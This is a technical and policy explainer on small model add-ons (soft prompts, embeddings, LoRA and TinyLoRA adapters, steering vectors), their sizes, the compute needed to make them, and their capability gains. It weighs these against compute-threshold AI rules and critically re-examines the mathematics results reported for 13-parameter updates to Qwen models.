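# Small model add-ons that carry capabilities, and what compute-based AI rules miss

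## What are these small files, and why do rules based on compute matter to them?

An update of 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of plain text, is enough to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct noticeably better at school mathematics. The model's four weight files, which the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download, total about 15 gigabytes, nearly 600 million times the size of the update. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update by training 13 new numbers of two bytes each and leaving the model's own 7.6 billion numbers unchanged.

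The update is an extreme case of an add-on, a small file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the model. Add-ons range from a few bytes to a few hundred megabytes, and each works on top of an existing model, called its base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is open-weight, which means anyone can download it, and anyone with suitable hardware can make an add-on for it without asking Qwen. Laws on advanced AI have mostly used the amount of computation in a model's training to identify which models need scrutiny, and making an add-on usually adds very little to that amount.

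### How a model runs, and where an add-on goes in

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed scheme for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question.

To run the model, software first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 151,643 ordinary tokens in the Qwen2.5 vocabulary. Each token is matched in a table to a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the model then works only with these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers, 28 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Each layer multiplies the vectors by its weights, mixes in information from the other tokens, and passes on the result. These altered vectors are the model's activations. They exist only while the model runs, and they differ with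 every input. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

So one can intervene on a model's weights, its input or its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares these to changes in a journey across a landscape. Changing the weights reshapes the landscape, changing the input moves the starting point, and changing the activations deflects the traveller on the way.

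The four kinds of add-on are soft prompts, learned embeddings, adapters and steering vectors. A soft prompt is a learned sequence of vectors placed in the input where word vectors would normally go. A learned embedding is one or a few such vectors that stand for a new word or concept. An adapter is a small set of trained weights that works alongside the base model's frozen weights. The most common way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which writes the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two much thinner grids. A steering vector is a vector that software adds to the activations while the model runs.

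The add-on leaves the base model's files unchanged, so removing it restores the original behaviour. *Tina* (2025), which describes a family of small reasoning models trained with LoRA, lists this as one of the method's advantages, since an operator can switch the reasoning behaviour on or off without storing a second full copy of the model.

### Pretraining and the training that follows it

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The training program feeds the model enormous quantities of text, has it predict each next token, and nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the true token more probable. For Qwen2.5 the text came to 18 trillion tokens. The product is a pretrained checkpoint, which can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. Qwen recommends against using its own pretrained checkpoints for conversation until someone has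 trained them further. (Developers often keep the name "base model" for this stage. An add-on's base model can be a pretrained checkpoint or a finished assistant.)

Further training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of the output its developer wants. Qwen2.5's fine-tuning used more than a million such examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

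Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in how much information the training signal carries. A worked solution to a maths problem may run to hundreds of tokens, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all of them, including accidents of phrasing. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit per attempt. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their 26-byte update, and they hypothesize that this sparser signal allowed so few numbers to hold the result.

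### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

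For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, explains where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight is used in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each weight should change, takes twice as many operations, so it adds another 4.

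Qwen2.5-7B has 7.6 billion weights and was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This way of estimating compute is approximate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 such estimates with estimates based on the chips used and the hours they ran. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

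### Why legislators count compute

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a United States executive order, since revoked, set it at 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) criticizes such rules for applying to the training run and ignoring what happens to a model afterwards. Training Qwen2.5-7B, before any add-ons, took about one-twelfth of the compute in the EU threshold.

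Legislators care about dangerous capability and use compute as a stand-in for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured in practice. Compute is practical to measure. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them closely, so they can estimate the total compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the data or the design. Using more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million and for 10²⁶ at $70 million, so a threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. A threshold also keeps the regulator's list of models short. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3,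 in February 2025, and Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The link between compute and capability is the more contested part of the case. It rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is imperfect and that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and say that tests of what a model can do should then determine what its developer must do.

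Heim and Koessler would also count only pretraining compute. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that so many downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring every version would be impractical. This is a reasonable argument about paperwork, but the same paper cites estimates that enhancements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an enhancement worth a factor of ten would make it perform like a model at the European threshold on the tasks that the enhancement serves, while barely increasing its total compute. To address this, Heim and Koessler say testers should apply such enhancements themselves when they measure a model's capabilities.

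The difficulty has grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, but they accept that its correlation with capability has weakened. They cite the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose developer spent an estimated 20 percent of the compute budget on the later stages of training.

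### Size, cost and gain

An add-on's file size, the compute used to make it and the capability a model gains from it are separate quantities, and they are out of proportion to one another by many orders of magnitude. The update is only 26 bytes, but that doesn't mean it took almost no compute to make or that it can't add much capability.

A file's size depends on how many numbers its maker chose to train. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the range of sizes for ordinary LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B and for LoRA-XS, a much smaller variant. The "rank" in the table sets the width of the added grids of numbers.

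| Trained for Qwen2.5-7B | Numbers trained | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The 13-parameter update | 13 | 26 bytes |
| LoRA-XS adapter, rank 1 | 196 | 392 bytes |
| LoRA-XS adapter, rank 32 | about 200,000 | about 400 kilobytes |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1 | about 2.5 million | about 5 megabytes |
| LoRA adapter, rank 32 | about 81 million | about 160 megabytes |
| The whole model | 7.6 billion | about 15 gigabytes |

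The 26 bytes hold only the 13 trained numbers. To apply them, a user also needs the base model and the fixed random grids that spread those numbers across all the model's layers.

Compute doesn't shrink in proportion to the file, because training even one number means running the entire model. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen weight still takes 4 of the usual 6 operations per token. Those 4 cover the forward pass and the part of the backward pass that carries the error signal down through the layers. Freezing a weight saves only the other 2, which calculate the change to the weight itself.

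The settings that Morris and colleagues published give an upper limit on the compute their update used. They went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four answers to each problem every time, which makes 90,000 answers of at most 4,096 tokens. Writing an answer takes 2 operations per weight per token and training on it takes 4, so the total cannot be much above 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single A100 running at ordinary efficiency could do this in a day or two. The total is about one fifty-thousandth of the pretraining compute and some 600,000 times below the European threshold. They repeated the run with seven learning rates and three random starts, but all 21 runs together are still tens of thousands of times below the threshold.

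Training all 7.6 billion weights on the same answers would have taken 8 operations per weight per token instead of 6. Making the update nearly 600 million times smaller therefore saved only about a quarter of the arithmetic. The run took little compute mainly because it used few tokens and started from a model that Qwen had already trained with 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gain is the change in what the model can do once someone applies the add-on, and neither file size nor training compute predicts it well. The 26-byte update raised the score on one test of school mathematics by 15 percentage points, while a 160-megabyte adapter might only give a chatbot a company's house style. Erben and colleagues report two cases of ordinary fine-tuning that show how loosely compute and gain are related. Specialised training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a maths benchmark from 45 to 68 percent,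 using about 2 percent of the model's original compute. The far larger Tülu 405B was trained to favour the better of two answers, as graded by another AI model. That training used roughly an 80,000th of the original compute and barely improved Tülu's average score. Gain also depends on the combination of file, base model and task, so a figure for school mathematics does not show how much the same file would help with chemistry or hacking.

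A compute threshold measures only the computation used to make a file. Size matters to anyone who hopes to trace or intercept these files, since a few hundred bytes will fit in an email or a line of program code. The laws are ultimately about the gain in capability, which is the hardest of the three to measure in advance. How much can these files change a model's capability, and on what kinds of task? And if making one hardly changes the count of operations, what else could a regulator, a developer or a hosting site detect?

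## How do soft prompts, embeddings, adapters and steering vectors change a model?

Where an add-on enters the model's arithmetic largely determines how big its file is and who can use it, and therefore what anyone could detect. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 382 methods from 138 papers, but a handful of formulas covers the main ones. The sizes below are for a language model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same dimensions as LLaMA-7B, with each number stored in two bytes.

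### Soft prompts and prefixes

When a user types an instruction, the model's embedding table supplies a fixed vector for each token. Prompt tuning, the method for making a soft prompt, bypasses the table for the first few positions and lets training choose the vectors there. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put L learned vectors of width d in front of the user's text:

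input to the first layer = [p₁, …, p_L, x₁, …, x_n]

The x's are the ordinary vectors for the user's n tokens, and the p's are the soft prompt. As in ordinary training, the program carries the error back through the whole model, but it adjusts only the p's. The model's weights, including the embedding table, stay frozen.

The maker has to store only the L × d grid. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers come to 81,920 numbers, or 164 KB. Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors by default and trained them for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, but they found that using more than 20 improved results only marginally. Their largest model, with 11 billion weights, did well with a single vector.

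Searching instead for a better instruction in ordinary words is much harder. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Words are discrete, whereas a program can adjust the numbers in a vector by tiny amounts in the direction that reduces the error. This usually finds a useful soft prompt, though not necessarily the best one. Soft prompts add a little work at every use, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods. The model has to process the L extra positions, which also leave less room for the user's text.

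Prefix tuning goes further into the model, and to follow it one needs to know how a layer mixes information between tokens. This step is attention. From each token's activations, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. It compares the query of token i with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

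tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, vⱼ is the value of token j, and tᵢ is the output. A layer usually has several of these mechanisms, called heads, running in parallel.

The vectors of a soft prompt have keys and values too, but the frozen layers compute them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) made the keys and values themselves trainable, with a separate set for every layer. A prefix of 20 positions has 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers, about 5.2 million, and takes up 10.5 MB, 64 times as much as the soft prompt. It is smaller in models whose heads share keys and values. Li and Liang found direct training unstable, so they generated the prefix with an auxiliary network and discarded the network after training.

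On one of Li and Liang's datasets, ten passes through 22,000 examples took about two hours with prefix tuning and three with full fine-tuning, although the prefix held only a thousandth as many numbers as the model. Prefix tuning attracted them because a server could keep one copy of the model and apply each user's prefix to that user's requests, even when it processed requests from several users together.

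### Learned embeddings in image models

An image model that works from written descriptions also begins by turning words into vectors. A text encoder combines them into a code, and a second network produces the picture by removing noise in stages, guided by the code. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added one invented word to such a model's vocabulary. They call the method textual inversion. They wrote the new word as S\*, took three to five pictures of an object or a style, and trained only the word's vector v:

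v\* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_θ(y))‖²

In this formula, z_t is a compressed training picture with added noise ε, and t sets the amount of noise. y is a sentence such as "A photo of S\*", c_θ is the text encoder, and ε_θ is the network that predicts the noise. Both networks stay frozen, so training can reduce the error only by moving v to a place in the embedding space that makes the existing model draw this particular object.

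Gal and colleagues started v at the vector of a rough description such as "cat" and trained it for 5,000 steps on two graphics processors, using a model with 1.4 billion weights. The finished add-on is a single vector. It would take 8 KB at a width of 4,096, and it takes less in most image models because their text encoders are narrower. People can then use the invented word like any other, for example to ask for an oil painting of S\*, or combine two learned words in one sentence to get one person's toy in another person's drawing style. Gal and colleagues also asked people to describe the same objects in up to 30 words. These captions left out details that were preserved in the single vector, such as the colour pattern on a teapot.

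### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning turns a layer's grid of weights, the matrix W, into W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many numbers as W itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, restricted the change to the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The maker chooses the rank, r. W stays frozen, so only A and B need to be trained and stored. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A and B have 65,536 parameters each. Their total of 131,072 is 0.78 percent of the 16.8 million in W and takes up 262 KB. Adapting four such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers produces a file of about 34 MB.

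An activation x passes through both the old matrix W and the new pair, A and B, and the layer adds the results to get Wx + BAx. Multiplying by A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and multiplying by B expands those 16 back to 4,096. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to only 16 combinations of input features and shift the output in only 16 independent directions. Training starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

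Li and colleagues proved that an adapter of rank r can't produce a change of rank above 2r, whatever starting values the maker chooses, as long as the model begins unchanged. But someone can merge a finished adapter into the weights and train another on top. After K such rounds the total change can have a rank of K × r, so a series of small files can add up to a change that no single one of them could make.

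Hu and colleagues tried LoRA on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB and the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Training ran only 25 percent faster. The memory saving matters more in practice, because it lets people with much less hardware train the model. It arises because training software normally keeps running records for each number it adjusts and can drop them for frozen ones. Later variants shrink the trained part again. LoRA-XS freezes both thin matrices and trains only a small r × r grid between them, and the 13-parameter update trains even fewer numbers.

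Since BA has the same shape as W, its owner can merge it into the weights. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original and looks like any other full-size model. Only someone who still has the adapter can subtract BA to restore W, apart from rounding error. Older adapters were small extra layers that couldn't be merged this way. Hu and colleagues found that these layers slowed a version of GPT-2 by 21 to 30 percent on short single requests.

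### Steering vectors

For steering, software changes a token's activations at a chosen layer by simple addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector of a token, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The file is 8 KB for one layer, or 262 KB with a separate vector for each of the 32 layers.

The simplest way to get v needs no training. One runs the model on prompts that differ in a single respect, records the activations at the chosen layer, and subtracts:

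v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

Ostermann and colleagues give the example of contrasting "Love" with "Hate". Steering assumes that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so moving the activations along a direction strengthens the concept. Ostermann and colleagues accept that this may hold only approximately, but say that an approximation is enough for steering.

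Making such a vector takes very little compute. A hundred pairs of 50-token prompts contain 10,000 tokens, and the model only runs forwards, which takes 2 operations per weight per token. For a model with 7 billion weights, the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. One A100 processor can do this in roughly a second, and the European threshold is about 70 billion times higher.

The other way is to train v by gradient descent, much like a soft prompt. The maker freezes the model, collects examples of the output they want, and adjusts v until the model makes that output more probable:

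v\* = the v that minimises −log p(y | x, with v added to h)

The maker needs only examples of good answers and no longer has to find prompts that isolate a concept. But the program has to run the model backwards as well as forwards over all the training examples. Ostermann and colleagues judge that vectors trained this way carry over better to new situations than vectors computed from contrasts, but need more data and computation. Both methods produce files of the same size and format.

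### What access each one needs

Someone who can reach a closed model only through a text interface can't insert a vector, replace a weight or alter an activation, so they can't attach any of these add-ons unless the provider offers that as a service. The provider can attach all of them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers reach an application only through its public interface, while the platform's operator typically has the model's weights. It proposes that operators add a soft prompt after the application's hidden instructions to make the model less likely to reveal those instructions.

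Providers can allow some of this access. They can sell fine-tuning, where the customer sends examples and the provider trains and keeps the adapter. Some researchers have called for hosted models to accept learned prefixes in place of text. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can use every kind of add-on with it.

| Add-on | Size in the example model | Access needed to apply it | Cost to make | How to undo it | Combining several |
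|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 164 KB for 20 vectors; 10.5 MB as a prefix in every layer | Input vectors, or each layer's keys and values for a prefix | Gradient training through the whole model | Leave the vectors out | Can share one input, but each takes up space |
| Learned embedding | 8 KB per vector | The embedding table | Gradient training, sometimes on only three pictures | Delete the invented word | Use several invented words in one sentence |
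| LoRA adapter, rank 16 | 262 KB for one matrix; 34 MB for four in every layer | The weights | Gradient training, with much less memory than full fine-tuning | Unload it, or subtract BA after merging | Add the products together; they may interfere |
| Steering vector | 8 KB for one layer; 262 KB for all 32 | Activations while the model runs | Forward runs only, or gradient training | Stop adding the vector | Add the vectors together; results are mixed or little studied |

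Combining add-ons takes only simple arithmetic, but the result is hard to predict. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews work that mixes adapters so that a model can handle tasks beyond those each adapter was trained for, but Ostermann and colleagues describe combining several LoRA adapters cleanly as an unsolved problem. People can also combine different kinds of add-on, as Hu and colleagues did with LoRA and prefix tuning. Each add-on also depends on its base model. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model of another width, and even in another model of the same width, the same direction may mean something else.

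### What a prefix can and cannot do to attention

To judge an add-on by its type, it helps to know whether some types are too weak to matter. Theorists have studied this most closely for soft prompts and prefixes. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) ranked the methods by what they can express. Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but neither is true in reverse. When they tried each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations, but by varying a single learned vector they found at least 46,812, without searching exhaustively.

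They also proved a limit. Suppose a prefix has one position and token i gives it the attention weight aᵢ. All the weights must still add up to 1, so those on the user's text shrink by a common factor:

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − aᵢ)

If a token gave 0.6 of its attention to one word and 0.2 to another, and the prefix now takes half, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1. The first word still counts for three times as much as the second. The output of the head becomes

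t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ + aᵢ v_s

where v_s is the prefix's value. The prefix thus pulls the output towards a fixed vector, and the user's text affects only how hard it pulls. This is close to what a steering vector does, except that the strength varies from token to token. Fine-tuning the matrices that produce queries and keys, with LoRA or in full, can change the three-to-one ratio itself.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small models. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but prefix tuning scored zero because the model's single attention head still attended to the smallest digits first. They trained another small model on four tasks without indicating which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix could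 select any of the four and raise its accuracy to at least 90 percent. In a 40-layer model, a prefix reached 93 percent accuracy on a task that combined two skills the model had been trained on, sorting and then adding one. It scored 1 percent on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a simple task that needs a skill the model hadn't been trained on.

The proof covers a single attention layer. In a deeper model, a prefix that alters one layer's output can indirectly change attention in later layers. Petrov and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the effect is still narrower than that of fine-tuning. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in modern language models and found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably but still perform badly. Fixed attention is therefore a poor explanation for the weakness of prefixes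 in large models.

Wang and colleagues blame the sharing of attention between prefix and text. With a long prefix, aᵢ is large and the user's text has too little influence on the output. With a long text, including the long chains of reasoning that current models generate, aᵢ is small and the prefix has little effect. When they moved the learned part outside the attention average, so that it no longer competed with the text, scores on six tests with little training data averaged 29.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary prefix tuning. This fits their explanation, but the new design also has a more flexible trained component, which may account for some of the gain. Similarly, Yu and colleagues proved that if a text prompt is much longer than the task, the model will very probably give the same answer to every question of the same length.

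Other results seem to point the opposite way. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as one likes. Despite the word "Pretrained" in the title, they constructed the head's weights for the proof instead of training them. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. In the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the permitted error multiplies their upper bound on the required length by more than 10¹¹³, though a shorter prefix might be enough. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a comparable result for text prompts, that some fixed model can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable prompt. This proof also concerns a model that exists mathematically, and doesn't show that Qwen or LLaMA is such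 a model.

Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that the weights don't need to be specially built. For a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights, they showed how to calculate a soft prompt that makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function. Each vector in the prompt encodes one input to the function and its correct output. Attention compares the user's input with the stored inputs and averages the outputs of the nearest ones, so the prompt is in effect a table of answers and the network only interpolates between them. The table grows quickly as problems become more complex. For a function that varies in ten independent directions, their formula requires about 64 times as many vectors to halve the error.

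The two sets of results are compatible. A soft prompt can supply a wholly new function if it is long enough to encode the function in full, and Petrov and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that their examples of powerful soft prompts worked as lookup tables. Twenty vectors are too few to hold a table of chemistry or programming, so a prompt that short has to rely on what the model can already compute. Even where such a table exists, training may not find it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used prefixes to test what linguistic information a model holds, also trained them on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Those prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

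Soft prompts also have limits in trained models and on simple tasks. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, no soft prompt can make a given one-layer model reproduce certain pairs of examples that share a token. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt it to only two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal, and changing the weights gave more flexibility. These limits apply to soft prompts and prefixes. A LoRA adapter can create new attention patterns, and if its rank is high enough, it can change a matrix in any way that full fine-tuning can.

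## How much do small adapters and soft prompts improve a model?

Reinforcement learning with an adapter of a kilobyte or less can bring some models' scores on mathematics tests close to what training every weight would achieve. Supervised fine-tuning needs far larger adapters to do the same, and even those fall short when the dataset is large enough. The reported gains from the smallest adapters depend heavily on the model's score before training, and published figures for that score differ by as much as 15 percentage points.

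### From millions of numbers to 13

Even at rank 1, its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains one number for every row and every column of each matrix it adapts, or about 2.5 million numbers for Qwen2.5-7B. TinyLoRA, the method Morris and colleagues used for their 26-byte update, builds on LoRA-XS to train fewer.

LoRA-XS starts from singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. It takes the r strongest patterns of a weight matrix W and trains only a small grid, R, that recombines them:

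W′ = W + U Σ R Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions of the patterns, and Σ contains their strengths. All three come from W and stay frozen. R has r × r numbers however wide the model is, so at rank 1 each matrix needs only one trained number.

TinyLoRA then writes R itself as a mixture of fixed random grids:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Training adjusts only the short vector v. The file doesn't need to store the random grids P, because software can regenerate them. Finally, several matrices share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adaptable matrices in each, or 196 in total. If each matrix had its own v with one number, the file would hold 196 numbers. With 13 numbers, each could serve 15 or 16 matrices. In the extreme case, one number serves the whole model. The random grids then fix the direction of the change before training, and training sets only how far to move along it.

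Morris and colleagues kept only the two strongest patterns of each matrix because including more made the results worse. They suspect that extra patterns make such a short vector harder to train. Sharing a vector worked better between matrices at a similar depth in the model than between matrices of the same type.

### The results in mathematics

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. In the reinforcement learning runs, a model received a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one.

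| Numbers trained | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single number added about 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million numbers. Morris and colleagues' account of this experiment has two inconsistencies. They mostly name the model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but one passage about the same graph reports 94.7 percent with 13 numbers for Qwen3-8B, a newer model. They also give 95 percent as the score for 120 numbers in one place and for 10,000 in another. The gap between the two training methods is larger than these discrepancies.

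For harder tests, they trained on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged the scores on six tests, including GSM8K, olympiad problems and AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils.

| Numbers trained, 7-billion model | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 54.4 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

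Some of these tests are very small. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so a rise from 3.3 to 16.7 percent means five correct answers instead of one.

The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needed more trained parameters. Full training raised its average score from 32.7 to 48.0. Training 16 parameters achieved 29 percent of that gain, 63 achieved 47 percent and 504 achieved 88 percent. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of full training's performance on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues infer that models with a trillion weights may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. This is a long extrapolation from an easy test. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists GSM8K scores of 94.8 and 95.9 percent for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter instruction models before this further training, so the larger models have little room to improve.

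In 2021, Lester and colleagues found a similar trend with soft prompts, which did much worse than full training on small models but matched it on a model with 11 billion weights. However, they tested language understanding. Wang and colleagues later got poor results from prefixes in modern models, which is a reason not to expect soft prompts to match full training on reasoning tasks.

Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama reached 85 percent on GSM8K with about 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five.

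### How good was the model before training?

The two tables give different GSM8K scores for the untrained 7-billion model, 76 percent in one and 88.2 in the other, because the scores belong to different models. Morris and colleagues acknowledge taking the untrained and fully trained rows of the second table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That paper lists the same figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the pretrained checkpoint. The rows in between are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the finished assistant.

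The rise from 40.3 to 50.1 combines the effects of Qwen's own further training and the 13 numbers, and the table doesn't separate them. The statement that 196 numbers keep 87 percent of the improvement has the same flaw. Comparisons between the adapters are still sound because they all started from the same model. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are also sound, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train a model of that size.

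The 76 percent is harder to explain. The Qwen team scored the pretrained checkpoint at 85.4 percent on GSM8K and the instruction-trained version at 91.6. If the instruction-trained version gets only 76, it is probably losing marks for something other than its mathematics, such as putting the answer where the scoring program doesn't look for it. The pattern repeats wherever Qwen published a comparable score:

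| Model and test | Untrained, by Morris and colleagues | After training a few numbers | Untrained, by the Qwen team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76 | 91 (13 numbers) | 91.6 |
| 7B-Instruct, MATH | Not comparable | 74.6 (13 numbers) | 75.5 |
| 3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76.0 | 86.1 (504 numbers) | 86.7 |
| 3B-Instruct, MATH | 55.0 | 66.6 (504 numbers) | 65.9 |

In each case, the small update raises the model's score to roughly what its developers had measured without any update. (Morris and colleagues used 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.) The simplest explanation is that their prompts and scoring lowered the original models' scores by 10 to 15 points, and that training taught the models to answer in the form the scoring program accepted. Format and prompting could therefore account for the entire 15-point gain from training 13 numbers.

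This is an upper limit, because the Qwen team may have chosen prompts that suited its models unusually well, and a developer has an interest in high scores. The further rise to 95 percent with 120 numbers also exceeds anything the Qwen team measured for the untrained model. On AMC, another competition, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 23.4 to 47.5 percent with 504 numbers, but there is no score from the Qwen team to compare. To measure the share due to format, someone would have to test the trained and untrained models with the same carefully chosen prompt. The result matters for policy because, if a 26-byte file only has the same effect as a good prompt, users could get the same improvement by typing that prompt.

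### Had Qwen seen the problems before?

Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve at mathematics because of their pretraining data. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, citing work by Wu and colleagues (2025) on contaminated test data. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, an extensive study of adapters from September 2025, used a Llama model for its reinforcement learning experiments on GSM8K and MATH. It avoided Qwen models because their pretraining data improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what they learn afterwards.

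Qwen's training data could have contained the test problems themselves, or only many similar ones. The Qwen team tried to exclude the test problems by removing any training passage that shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order, if those tokens made up at least 60 percent of the shorter text. Such a filter catches copies and light edits but can miss thoroughly reworded problems. It isn't meant to remove problems that are merely similar, and training on those is a legitimate way to make a model better at mathematics.

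Qwen2.5 models start with an advantage. Zeng and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter checkpoints already checked their work and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, and that training changed these habits very little. In Mistral-Small-24B, training raised the share of answers showing these habits from almost none to about half. Training also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 39.7 to 79.2 percent. So reinforcement learning can work without Qwen's advantage, but these gains came from training every weight rather than a small adapter.

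There is little evidence that tiny adapters improve models outside the Qwen family. A Llama model with a 500-parameter adapter scored 85 percent, but the Qwen team measured 84.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama instruction model without one, so the adapter may have added little.

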